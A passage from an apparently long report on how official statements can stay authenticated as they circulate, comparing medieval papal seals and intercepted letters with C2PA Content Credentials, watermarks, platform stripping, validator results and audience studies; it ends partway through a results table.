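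A social media platform converts each upload into several versions for different screens and connection speeds, and its software may leave out the manifest. Copying the manifest across unchanged would not help, because it contains a hash of the file the ministry signed. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* points out that re-encoding breaks the match with the hash even if the picture looks the same. To preserve the history, the platform would have to sign its own version and include the ministry's manifest as an ingredient. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms explore this.

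A screenshot is a new picture of whatever was on the screen, and it starts without a manifest. C2PA tells organisations to work from the original exported file and avoid screenshots and re-exporting. A press office can impose that rule on its staff but not on the public.

A credential can also be lost on the way to a television viewer. Version 2.3 of the standard extended credentials to live video for broadcasting and streaming, according to C2PA, but a viewer benefits only if the station preserves the credential and the set or player can read it. Someone might also photograph the television with a camera that signs its pictures. The new credential would be technically valid, but only for a photograph of a screen. C2PA lists this as a threat because people may mistake the picture for a photograph of the event itself.

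*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* measures these losses by a signal's durability, which it defines as the probability that somebody can still recover the signal after the changes media undergo as they actually circulate. Suppose that 1,000 people see the boil-water video. If 200 watch the ministry's own file, 700 watch platform copies without the manifest and 100 watch a screen recording, the credential's durability is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2, and a stronger signature would not change it.

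### What the platforms keep and display

The best-known test of the platforms, from October 2025, is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The newspaper made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file had a Content Credential naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it on eight platforms with their default settings. All eight stripped the credential, and none gave users another way to see it. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", which did not mention AI and was in a description that they had to click to open.

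The test used a single video, and Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, which together owned four of the eight platforms, sat on C2PA's steering committee, so unfamiliarity with the standard cannot explain the result.

Later tests have used far more files, but they measure something different, which is how often platforms correctly label AI-made content. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, put 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms over three weeks in the autumn of 2025. Only 169, about a third, received a correct AI label. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second round in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool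 that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform.

| Platform | The Washington Post's video, October 2025 | Indicator's AI posts, March 2026 | Young and colleagues' AI image, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | No notice | 67% labelled | Credential icon appeared automatically |
| Pinterest | No notice | 67% labelled | Not included |
| YouTube | Notice in the description | About half labelled | Label after the uploader declared AI |
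| TikTok | No notice | About a third labelled | Label after the uploader declared AI |
| Instagram | No notice | 15 of 105 images labelled | Label after the uploader declared AI |

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary from the news industry's technical standards body, adds that in the March round LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. So five months later, LinkedIn and Pinterest would probably have labelled a Sora video like the Post's.

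A platform can read a file's manifest when the file arrives, add an AI label and then discard the manifest, so the label does not show that the credential survived. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. People in the town that receives the boil-water video need to know whether the ministry issued it, and an AI label does not show that. If the ministry filmed the video with an ordinary camera, it may not have a label.

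LinkedIn comes closest to what an official publisher needs. In the comparison by Young and colleagues, its users could select the icon and read details from the credential. YouTube uses credentials to show a "Captured with a camera" notice in the expanded description if the creator used supported equipment, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). YouTube has since announced that it would label videos with significant AI use even if their creators don't disclose it. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* reports that creators can dispute a label, but not if C2PA data confirm that AI generated the whole video. YouTube evidently gives the credential more weight than the uploader's word.

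TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. According to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), the same announcement included stronger spam detection and an AI literacy hub in the app. These measures may help users recognise synthetic videos, but they do not preserve a ministry's signature.

Two other platforms have turned to methods that do not need a credential. In November 2026, X was testing a way to detect and tag possible AI posts automatically, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026). A few weeks later, Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) reported that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labelling their own AI content.

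California's AI Transparency Act may force a change. From January 2027 it will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follow a widely adopted standard, keep them as far as is technically feasible and let users inspect them. Young and colleagues, who summarised the act while legislators were still amending it, warn that platforms may also end up displaying older kinds of metadata that anyone can edit. The act requires platforms to show whether AI or a camera produced the content, but it does not require them to name the ministry that issued it. If a platform keeps the manifest and lets users open it, they can look for the name there.

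### Statements that consist only of words

Many official statements have no picture or sound. C2PA has gradually extended its standard to cover them. Version 1.4, from November 2023, added e-books and common office document formats, according to a list of changes that Rosenthol of Adobe sent to a web standards group. Version 2.3 added plain text, and the current version, 2.4, has three methods for text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, from a company that says it wrote C2PA's text specification, describes them:

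- In plain text, software writes the manifest as a run of invisible characters after the last word.
- In structured text, such as XML, it adds a marked block that contains the manifest or a link to it.
- In a web page, it puts the manifest or a link in a part of the code that browsers do not display.

The invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting, and they can if someone copies the whole statement. A journalist who quotes only the first sentence leaves them out. One who copies only the last sentence may include them, but the hash will not match because the rest of the text is missing. Copying words from a web page also leaves out the page's hidden code.

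Length is another obstacle. The plain-text method uses one invisible character for each byte of the manifest, and a manifest is normally thousands of bytes long because it includes a certificate and a signature. The 16-character statement "The port is open" would need a credential hundreds of times its length, and an ordinary text message holds at most 160 characters.

The method also has critics among the people who maintain Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that Unicode's rules do not allow. The committee had already agreed that similar information belonged in a layer above the text, partly because invisible control characters can disrupt searching and display. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's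 design is unlikely to cause those problems. For a ministry, the practical risk is that a program that removes stray invisible characters from a text will also delete the credential.

Hiding a watermark in the wording is no better. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that text is harder to watermark than pictures or sound because it offers fewer free choices in which to hide a signal. Some methods mark a finished text by swapping synonyms, which can change its meaning slightly. No government could accept that in a tax notice or a court order. AI systems can instead watermark text as they write it, and Masnick (2026) reports in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* that Anthropic has begun to do so under EU rules. Such a mark indicates that somebody used AI but does not identify the issuer, and a genuine notice that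 a ministry drafted with AI might carry it.

A signed PDF is the safer choice for most written statements. It keeps the whole text together, but a sentence copied out of it doesn't carry the signature, so the quotation needs a link back to the document.

### Letters opened on the way

Early modern governments that intercepted letters usually wanted the seal to reach the recipient looking untouched. In 1586 Mary, Queen of Scots, a prisoner at Chartley in Staffordshire, was writing to her supporters in cipher. Her letters travelled in beer barrels, a route that Sir Francis Walsingham, Elizabeth I's principal secretary, controlled without her knowledge. His agents opened the letters, copied them, closed them again and sent them on. Arthur Gregory was the expert on seals, and Thomas Phelippes deciphered the text.

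In July 1586 Anthony Babington wrote to Mary, Queen of Scots, about a plan to free her and kill Elizabeth. Before Mary's reply reached him, Walsingham's men added a postscript in her cipher, asking for the names of the six would-be assassins. Babington had little reason to suspect it, since the letter came by the usual route in the agreed cipher. The government executed him in September and Mary the following February. At her trial Mary demanded to see the incriminating letter in her own hand, but the prosecution had only copies.

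A digital signature over the whole letter would have exposed the forged postscript. But Walsingham's men could have removed the signature and delivered the altered letter without it. That would have worked unless Babington expected every letter from Mary to have one. A hoaxer can likewise alter the boil-water video and circulate it without a signature.

By the eighteenth century several states had permanent offices for opening mail, which historians call black chambers. London's was the Secret Office, inside the General Post Office. Its clerks opened foreign diplomats' letters, copied them, resealed them and put them back in the post. Diplomats generally assumed this and relied on ciphers or their own couriers. Private correspondents knew less. In 1844 Giuseppe Mazzini, an Italian exile in London, suspected someone was reading his mail and had friends enclose poppy seeds and grains of sand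 in their letters. The letters arrived without them. The scandal reached Parliament, and the government closed the Secret Office that year.

Before envelopes were common, senders also folded a letter into its own packet and fastened it with part of the same sheet. Opening it tore the paper, so the letter's protection did not depend on wax alone. Conservators now call this letterlocking. Mary, Queen of Scots, used an elaborate version on her last letter, written to Henri III of France a few hours before her execution.

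A paper lock could not keep a determined official out of a letter, but it made secret opening harder because the torn paper was difficult to repair. The hard binding in a Content Credential also reveals tampering without preventing it. However, a platform can strip the credential and leave a picture that looks perfect, while an interceptor could not remove a paper lock without marking the letter. The lock's main purpose was secrecy, which hardly matters for a public warning.

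### Watermarks, fingerprints and the lookup service

C2PA's remedy for stripping is the durable credential. For the boil-water video it would work like this:

1. The ministry's software hides a reference number in the picture as an invisible watermark, signs the video and stores a copy of the manifest in an online database.
2. A platform strips the manifest from the video, but the watermark remains because it is part of the picture.
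3. A viewer's checking tool reads the number and asks the database for the matching manifest.
4. The tool compares the viewer's copy with the hash in the recovered manifest.

A fingerprint can replace the hidden number. It needs no change to the picture, so a ministry can also use it for videos it has already published.

The fourth step is the weak point because the hash will not match if the platform has re-encoded the video, even though nobody has changed what the viewer sees. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a tool could get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one its issuer had signed. In 16 of those, the file still had its own intact manifest. In the other four, the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly. A re-encoded copy therefore cannot reach high confidence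 by either route.

Tool makers have been advised to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, in case people trust the weaker ones too much. That would hide the recovered credential in the situation where stripping is most common. For official statements, a tool could instead display a notice that it has found a similar video from the ministry, with a link to the original. The viewer could then compare the two or follow the advice in the original. The tool would have to avoid labelling the copy as verified, because a hoaxer could have changed one word on the screen without disturbing the watermark.

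In the earlier example, suppose the watermark survives in 90 per cent of the platform copies and 80 per cent of the screen recordings. That adds 630 and 80 viewers to the 200 who have the ministry's own file. In total, 910 of the 1,000 could find the original, but still only 200 could confirm that the version they watched was unchanged.

Those survival rates are invented, but watermarks do withstand ordinary handling quite well. *Authenticated Contradictions* used a system from Meta to put a 256-bit mark into 500 AI-made images, then compressed or cropped the images or simulated a screenshot. An unmarked image matches about half of the bits by chance, so the test counted a mark as present if at least three-quarters of the bits were right. Every image met that threshold. A lookup system would have a harder task, because it would have to read an unknown reference number rather than detect a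 known mark. In the worst cropped image, about 25 of the 256 bits were wrong, so such a system would need spare bits to correct errors.

Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and a search can return several candidates, so Young and colleagues want a person to review the matches. They also report that nobody yet has a robust way to watermark purely black-and-white images, which include many scanned documents. They expect that a sophisticated attacker, such as a foreign state, could defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. The remedy therefore protects much better against careless platforms and ordinary hoaxers than against a hostile intelligence service.

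The lookup service has to keep running too. If the database is offline or has lost the manifest, the reference number can't be used to retrieve it. Young and colleagues leave open whether institutions should share one central collection of manifests or link many separate ones. C2PA also raises a privacy problem like that of live revocation queries, since whoever hosts a remote manifest may be able to see the internet addresses of the people who request it.

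The watermark and the signed record can contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions* showed that an image can have a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI and also carry a watermark identifying it as AI-made. C2PA's public checking tool reads only the manifest, but a tool that read both would detect the conflict. The study's combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, though it only had to look for a watermark specified in advance. A public tool would need access to the detectors of many companies, some of which keep them private to make their marks harder to forge or remove.

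### Keeping a way back to the original

Because an issuer cannot control what happens to copies, it should first keep a signed original on its own website at a permanent address. If the ministry corrects a statement, it should publish a new signed version and link the two, so that a reader with an old copy can still find the original. If a file format cannot hold a manifest, the ministry can store the manifest separately. C2PA's implementation guidance describes repositories for this purpose, and a website can send the manifest's location with the file so that the reader's software can find it.

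The ministry should then link every copy back to that original. A link in a post is enough on most platforms, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot of the picture alone. The ministry should also print a short web address inside the picture and at the end of the written text, and have the presenter read it out in a broadcast. A hoaxer can print the same address on a false notice, but a reader who follows it will not find that notice on the ministry's site. If the hoaxer prints a different address, the reader has to recognise that it isn't the ministry's, so the ministry should use one familiar domain for all its statements.

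The choice of format matters only after that. A signed PDF suits an order or regulation that people will forward as a whole. For a picture or video, the ministry can add a watermark and register its fingerprint, after testing both on the platforms it uses. The test should start with the ministry's real publishing software and end with the file that an ordinary user can download, because the credential may be lost before the statement is published.

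## Checking a statement that has arrived

A false statement can carry an intact seal or credential, and a genuine one can arrive without either. The recipient has to judge a statement from the copy in hand and whatever they can find out elsewhere.

### What a bishop checked

A bishop who doubted a papal letter first compared its lead seal, or bulla, with one he knew to be good, either from his own archive or from a circular like Innocent III's. If he had no specimen, he could count the dots on the seal. The University of Rochester prints the numbers that Martin of Troppau, a Dominican friar, gave in the thirteenth century. A true bulla had 73 dots round the rim on the apostles' side and 75 on the side with the pope's name. There were 25 round St Peter's head, 24 round St Paul's and 28 in Peter's beard.

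This list was reliable only for seals of its own time. Poole tabulates six successive dies for the apostles' side, and Martin's numbers match the last. The die in use until 1252 had 26 dots round St Paul's head, and the name side of Innocent III's bulla had only 48 round the rim. A careful reader using Martin's list would therefore have rejected a genuine letter of Innocent's. Poole doubts that people paid much attention to the rim on the name side, since every pope needed a new die and many died before the number of dots became familiar.

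The bishop next examined the cord and the parchment for the signs that Innocent described to Milan, and then the wording. The papal chancery addressed a bishop as "venerable brother" and almost everyone else as "beloved son", including a bishop-elect not yet consecrated. A king was "dearest son in Christ". In December 1200 Innocent wrote to the archbishop of Antivari, on the Adriatic coast, who had acted on a forged letter that called him a beloved son. Innocent pointed out that the archbishop could have seen the correct form in every letter he had received from the pope. He told him to examine the seal, cord, parchment and style of future letters so that he could tell false letters from true ones.

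The wording could also reveal deceit in a letter that the chancery itself had issued. In 1208 Innocent examined a letter that gave the name of the abbey of Bourgueil in French, although his chancery always used the Latin name. He concluded that if the letter had come from his own office, somebody had chosen the French name so that his officials would not recognise a well-known abbey.

A recipient who was still unsure could send the document back to Rome, as the canons of Milan did. The answer was authoritative but took weeks.

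### What a reader does with a file

The modern procedure also begins with the seal, in this case the content credential. C2PA tells readers to upload the file to Verify, a free website, to see whether the file has a credential and whether that credential is valid or trusted. C2PA then tells them to check who signed it, when and with what tool, and whether the signer declared any use of AI.

For an official statement, the reader also needs to look for the institution's own name in the newest manifest, and to find the original on the institution's website without following a link that came with the copy.

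Visiting the website does the same job as sending a letter back to Rome, but takes a minute. It also works for a copy that has lost its credential. A reader in a hurry would therefore do better to start there, and use a validator for files that can't be checked on the website, such as a recording that somebody else posted. The reader still has to compare the copy with the original carefully, since a changed date or street name is easy to miss. A statement's absence from the site is suspicious only if the ministry normally publishes all its statements there.

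The papal court took a similar shortcut in 1123, when the archbishops of Canterbury and York disputed which of them ranked higher. York's party produced unsealed copies of papal letters, and nobody asked about the seals because the court already knew the texts. Poole suggests that officials may have checked the recent letters against the papal registers and the older ones against Bede's history or a collection of papal letters.

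### Valid, trusted and none found

A "trusted" credential is a "valid" one whose signer is on the Trust List. C2PA lists a third result, "No Content Credentials found", which means that either nobody attached a credential with a suitable tool or the file lost it in transit.

Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*, the published code of an open-source library for building such tools, gives the exact rule. The library checks that the signature is correct and that the certificate was in date. It then looks at the list of failures:

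- If there are none, and the certificate traces back to the Trust List, the result is "trusted".
- If the only failure is an untrusted signer, the result is "valid".
- If there is any other failure, the result is "invalid".

The library applies a similar test to source files, so a ministry's new video can drop from "trusted" to "valid" if it uses an old clip with an untrusted signer. The library may also return "invalid" for an unchecked file if a developer has switched validation off.

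A hoaxer can therefore make a certificate in the ministry's name, sign a false video with it and get "valid", because the untrusted signer is the only failure. A reader who doesn't know C2PA's vocabulary could easily take the word as an endorsement. Even "trusted" refers only to the signing product. Every result is possible for both a genuine boil-water video and a false one:

| Result | A genuine video | A false video |
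|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The ministry signed it with a listed product | A hoaxer signed it with a listed product |
| Valid | The ministry's product is not on the list | A hoaxer made their own certificate |
| Invalid | A platform re-encoded it but kept the old manifest | Somebody changed the words after signing |
| None found | A platform stripped the credential | Nobody ever signed it |

To tell the two columns apart, the reader needs the ministry's verified name or the original on its website.

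### Validators that contradict one another

Two validators can legitimately disagree because C2PA requires all of them to recognise its Trust List but lets them add to it, so one may trust a signer that another does not. Golaszewski and colleagues therefore require only that conforming validators using the same version of the specification and the same trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid.

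The researchers found that widely used validators fell short of this. Inspect and Verifieddit, which disagreed about the AI picture from Nikon's camera, both conform to C2PA's programme. Users could also get conflicting answers about whether AI had made an image. The researchers blame missing information in the manifests, rules that leave developers too much freedom, and a certification process that does not examine source code. Their published summary gives examples but no rate, so it shows that contradictions happen but not how often a reader would encounter one.

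When two validators give conflicting results, the reader can't appeal to a higher authority among them. The pope could settle a dispute over a papal letter because he was also its supposed author. Similarly, only the ministry can say whether it issued a statement. The ministry could reduce the confusion by testing its own files in several validators and telling the public which results to expect.

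### The conformance programme

On 4 June 2025, C2PA opened a programme meant to prevent such contradictions. It covers products that make credentials, products that read them and the authorities that issue certificates. According to C2PA, by 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and new applicants had to queue.

C2PA describes a pass as an "independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. C2PA also says on its programme page that the public list of conforming products "guarantees interoperability" between them.

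The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says that applicants sign a legal agreement, supply evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answer questions from the programme's staff. The maker of a signing product must also explain how it creates and stores keys and how it guards against misuse. The product then receives one of two assurance levels, which the certificate authority writes into the product's certificates. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The level does not show how much of a photograph the signature covers, and the Pixel 10 Pro, from the same range, for example, leaves the location unprotected.

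Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the programme sets no security requirements for validators, relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and does not examine how products work. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which backs C2PA, largely supports the point about validators. It describes detailed security requirements for products that sign, but for validators it mentions only that they must produce correct results under the specification.

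Evidence from outside the study also supports the point about self-reporting. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes from a digital identity group's meeting shortly before the launch, records that participants in the first phase would "self-assert" that they met the requirements, because auditing was complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Yet C2PA's July 2026 guidance uses the same term for products outside the programme, and advises buyers to ask for a demonstration before choosing one. The earliest conforming products, at least, differed less from those outside the programme than that advice implies.

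The programme still involves more than filling in a form, because staff question the applicants and a company that lies breaks a contract. The full study by Golaszewski and colleagues also examined version 0.1 of the programme, so some details may have changed. But conformance does not guarantee that products work together, since two conforming validators gave opposite results for the Nikon picture. A ministry can reasonably use the list to choose software, provided it tests that software with its own files.

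### Reversal attacks

Even an accurate credential can mislead if a tool displays too little of it. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for deceptions that make genuine material look synthetic or vice versa.

In the first kind, somebody uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, such as removing a mark from the wall behind a minister. The new credential correctly records that AI edited the picture. If a platform reduces this record to the label "AI", people may dismiss the whole scene as invented. Nobody has forged anything, so a stronger signature would not help. Young and colleagues want tools to show where the picture was edited and, if possible, a small image of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

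The second kind gives an AI-made picture a credential stating that a camera took it, for example by misusing a stolen certificate. A validator can warn the reader only if it checks for revoked certificates and someone has reported the theft. Young and colleagues also describe a deception with unsigned metadata, in which someone changes the date to make an old disaster look current. Tools can prevent this by not displaying unsigned data as if it were verified.

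To limit such confusion, they suggest that tools show the public only high-confidence results. Weaker signals, such as a watermark on a file that has since changed, would go to forensic investigators, who can weigh them alongside other evidence. Journalists and human rights groups might also find these signals useful.

The drawback is that the public would often see no result. Young and colleagues expect most files to be uncertified until C2PA is more common. They worry that people will then distrust genuine recordings without credentials, including those that citizens make of atrocities. They suggest that if credentials became widespread, tools might start to display a notice when they cannot establish where a file came from. Whether such a notice would help depends on how many genuine files have credentials.

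### How much a missing credential proves

Suppose 1,000 copies of a minister's video statement are in circulation, 900 genuine and 100 fake (these numbers are invented). None of the fakes has a credential in the ministry's name. "Coverage" here means the share of genuine copies that still have that credential when somebody opens them.

| Coverage | Genuine copies without the credential | Fake copies without it | Chance that a copy without it is fake |
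|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 5% | 855 | 100 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

If 100 of 1,000 statements are fake, a reader who has not yet looked for a credential has a 10 per cent chance of holding a fake. If only 5 per cent of genuine statements carry credentials, finding none raises that chance to only 10.5 per cent. Rejecting every statement without a credential would exclude all 100 fakes but also 855 genuine statements. If 99 per cent of genuine statements carried credentials, the same policy would exclude only nine genuine ones.

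A missing credential multiplies the odds that a copy is fake by 1 divided by the share of genuine copies that lack one, regardless of how many fakes there are. If 5 per cent of genuine copies carry a credential, the odds are multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. If 99 per cent do, they are multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100.

Coverage also varies between channels. If the ministry signs everything on its own website, a file said to come directly from the site should have a credential, and its absence is a serious warning. On a platform that strips credentials from every upload, coverage is zero and a missing credential means nothing. C2PA advises people to be cautious with content that lacks credentials, which is sensible for the file said to come from the website. On the platform, that advice would apply equally to every post, so the NSA's advice not to count a missing credential automatically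 against a file is more suitable there.

A credential in the wrong name can be worse than none. Suppose that hoaxers sign 40 of the 100 fakes with an ordinary editing program. At 5 per cent coverage, 45 genuine copies have the ministry's credential, so a validator would report 85 copies as valid or trusted, of which 47 per cent would be fake. A reader who accepted any copy reported as valid would be fooled much more often than one who picked a copy at random. A reader who looked for the ministry's verified name would accept only the 45 genuine copies that it had signed.

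At the hearing of 1123, the papal court had to consider whether old papal privileges would have carried seals. Canterbury's party relied on privileges that had been forged in 1072, under Archbishop Lanfranc. They showed copies and said that the sealed originals were at home. When the court asked them to swear to this, they withdrew to confer, then said that the seals had perished or been lost. Some of those present laughed, since it was odd that the lead had perished while the parchment survived. Canterbury's men then suggested that popes had not used seals when the privileges were supposedly issued. The Romans replied that they still had sealed privileges from the time of Gregory the Great, more than five hundred years earlier.

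The account comes from Hugh the Chantor, who was on York's side. Poole notes that the court made a mistake, because genuine originals of that age would have been on papyrus. But the court reasoned soundly when it counted a missing seal against the privileges, because it had evidence that genuine ones had seals.

### Innocent III and false alarms

Strict checks also flag genuine documents with small mistakes. In 1207 somebody challenged a papal letter partly because the capital S of *Salutem*, the Latin greeting, had too long a tail and the letter named an archdeacon before a dean. Innocent III dismissed both objections as frivolous. In 1198 he had taken the same view of the order with a few erased letters, saying that such a thing should not make a wise man doubt.

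Poole credits Innocent with clearly distinguishing fatal faults from the casual errors that even a well-run chancery makes. The French name in the Bourgueil letter was also a small irregularity, but a deceiver had something to gain from it, while nobody gained from a long S. In another case, a litigant called a letter false because its seal lacked one dot. Innocent summoned the parties and reheard the whole dispute himself, so he did not rule on the dot.

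The chancery sometimes caused false alarms itself. Innocent III was consecrated more than a month after his election, and in the meantime he sealed letters with only the apostles' side of the bulla. Recipients in distant provinces had good reason to be suspicious of a half-blank seal. In April 1198 he issued a general letter confirming that these documents were as good as any others, to spare people the trouble and expense of checking. In 1252 the apostles' die broke while Innocent IV was at Perugia, and the engraver drew the heads on the replacement too coarsely. The pope sent out a notice to authenticate the new seal and later another to cancel it.

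A ministry can cause the same confusion by changing its signing software or the name in its identity assertion. It should announce the change on its website before the first affected statement goes out. Neither Innocent III nor Innocent IV managed to give such advance notice. A validator could help by giving the reason for an "invalid" result, although it often can't distinguish a file compressed by a platform from one altered by a forger. If the copy has the same words as the original on the ministry's website, a resident can follow its instructions whatever the validator reports.

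## Whether audiences checked

The forged letter that deceived the archbishop of Antivari addressed him as "son" instead of "brother", which should have been enough to expose it. In his rebuke of 5 December 1200, which Poole prints, Innocent III wrote that he had examined a copy and that both its content and its style were plainly false. He was more than a little astonished that the archbishop had believed it. He added that popes never addressed a single person in the plural, another rule he expected an archbishop to know. The copy of the rebuke later included in the Decretals has a garbled address that calls the archbishop a bishop.

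Good tests for a false letter existed, but the archbishop didn't use them. It is hard to say how common such failures to check were, and the evidence on whether people check Content Credentials is only a little better.

### Medieval recipients

People with something at stake did check. The canons of Milan, who stood to lose income, sent their doubtful letter back to Rome, and litigants challenged papal letters over a missing dot or an overlong S. Gerald of Wales, who wanted to become bishop of St David's and free it from Canterbury's authority, read even more closely. When Pope Innocent III showed him that the papal register of churches listed St David's under Canterbury, Gerald replied that the English churches were in the accusative case, as Canterbury's subjects, but the Welsh ones were not. Innocent conceded that this was a good point.

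People also paid attention to how letters reflected rank. In 1159 the emperor Frederick I addressed the pope in the singular and put his own name first, and a sharp exchange of letters followed. The archbishop of Antivari might have been expected to notice a letter that addressed him as "son", a lower form of address than the "brother" he was due.

Historians have written more about what seals meant than about whether recipients examined them. Michael Clanchy compared the seal on a charter to a relic, because people could see and touch the seal to learn the donor's wishes in a way that writing could not match. Brigitte Bedos-Rezak describes seals as active expressions of their owners' will. If recipients thought like this, the presence of a seal may have persuaded them without their comparing it with another. But a person can revere a seal and still compare it, so these interpretations do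 not show whether recipients checked.

The recipients of many local deeds had little reason to examine the seal. St Ethelbert's Hospital probably supplied the man who held the wax for Hugh's grant, so it would have known how the seal got there. Comparing seals became useful later, when the people present had died or one side denied the deed.

The surviving records can make recipients look either more or less careful than they were. Disputes produced letters, rulings and register entries, but a bishop who glanced at a seal, found it good and obeyed the letter left no record of having checked, so recipients can seem too careless. They can also seem too careful, because forgeries that nobody questioned were never recorded as forgeries. Even a forgery known to have succeeded may reveal little about whether its victims checked. Domenico Gentile's fifty or so forgeries had genuine seals, cords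 and approvals, so a careful recipient would probably have accepted them too. The Antivari case is better evidence because the mistake was visible in the greeting, but it is only one case.

### Padlocks and company names

Web browsers provide evidence from far more people. For many years they displayed a padlock beside the address of a site with an encrypted connection. Some also displayed the legal name of the company behind the site, if the company had bought an "extended validation" certificate. Certificate authorities spent days or weeks checking a company's legal identity before issuing one. This name is the closest precedent for a ministry's verified name in a Content Credential.

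In a 2008 eye-tracking test of Firefox 3.0, no participant who used the standard version noticed its new identity features. Understanding browser symbols was a smaller problem than noticing them. When Google surveyed 1,329 people about Chrome's connection symbols, most of those who were comfortable with technology had at least a basic grasp of the one for an encrypted site.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test, which Google ran in Chrome. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the company name from 1 per cent of users of the standard version and compared them with another 1 per cent who still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations. If people relied on the name, those who could no longer see it should have behaved more cautiously, for example by leaving sooner, submitting fewer forms or declining to fill in their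 saved card details.

Most of these measures did not change. People who saw the company name were more likely to click it and open the panel with details about the site, so it attracted some attention. The team also examined 20 leading sites separately, and removing the name slightly reduced visits to one of them.

The team also surveyed more than 1,800 people in the United States and Britain and found no sign that the company name made them more or less comfortable about logging in. In another survey, of more than 1,000 people, the team tried several ways of emphasising the important part of a web address to help people recognise a fraudulent page, but none made a significant difference. According to The Register (2019), 85 per cent of users saw nothing strange about one of the Google login pages in the tests.

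The field experiment used genuine sites, and nothing else about them looked suspicious, so it could not show whether people who already had doubts would look for the name. A resident who receives an unexpected order to leave home may be more alert than a customer visiting a familiar shop. Some people might also have reacted in ways Google did not measure, such as using a throwaway password.

Browser makers nevertheless acted on the evidence. Apple stopped displaying the company name in Safari in 2018, and Chrome's developers decided in 2019 to move it into the details panel. They conceded in Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* that no single study proved the indicator useless, but thought the research as a whole strongly suggested that it did not belong in the most visible part of the browser. They also described the change as part of a wider trend among browsers. In 2018 they had already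 announced that Chrome would gradually stop marking safe sites and mark only dangerous ones.

Thompson and colleagues recommend the same approach. They think a full-page warning is more promising than a reassuring symbol that people have to notice. The browser checks the certificate itself and interrupts only when something is wrong, so users no longer have to remember to look.

Content Credentials cannot simply copy browser warnings about unencrypted sites. A browser can treat an unencrypted site as abnormal because most sites are now encrypted, but most pictures and videos have no credential. Warnings on every unsigned file would appear so often that people would learn to ignore them. Warnings on every file with an invalid credential would also flag genuine statements that a platform had re-encoded.

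### Experiments with Content Credentials

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) carried out the best-known early experiment, reported in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. Their 595 participants, half in the United States and half in Britain, looked at nine pictures and videos in a mock Twitter feed. They rated how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same nine again with an added icon that opened a panel showing who had made the item and how it had changed.

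The credentials helped most with deceptive composites, which are pictures assembled from two or more sources. People trusted these less when the panel displayed the original pictures. Results for other items were mixed, and some people judged honest items less accurately. People also trusted a picture less when the panel reported that its history was incomplete or invalid, even if the picture was honest. The researchers concluded that people confuse the record's credibility with the picture's.

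One item in the study was an authentic photograph of a meteor that seemed to be falling into a volcano. Scientists calculated that it had come down about ten kilometres away. A credential could correctly show that nobody had altered the photograph, but the caption would still be false.

The experiment gave the credentials several advantages they would not have in ordinary use. Feng and colleagues showed participants beforehand where to click, and the software scrolled to each item and highlighted it. They also discarded responses from people who had no recorded activity in the feed or finished in under five minutes. The deceptive composites carried accurate records of their editing, which the researchers had reconstructed from fact-checkers' reports. A real hoaxer would remove such a record or never make one. The results are therefore evidence of how attentive people interpret credentials,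 but not of how many people would open one unprompted.

The BBC tested credentials on its own audience. Monday and Strappelli (2024), in *Does provenance build trust?*, report that displaying them had a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some increases. They also report that 83 per cent of people trusted the media more after seeing the credentials, but that figure comes from 1,200 people who chose to answer three multiple-choice questions. This group was unlikely to include people who had scrolled past the credentials.

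In late 2024, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway, published in 2026 as *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. Each person saw six news previews, three from a widely trusted source and three from a less trusted one. The pictures had either no label or one of three labels underneath: a Content Credentials logo, a short summary of the picture's origin, or a full account with edits and verification. People answered on seven-point scales. The table gives the average change compared with no label.

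| Label | Trust in the news source | Credibility of its images | How clear the image's origin seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Summary | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
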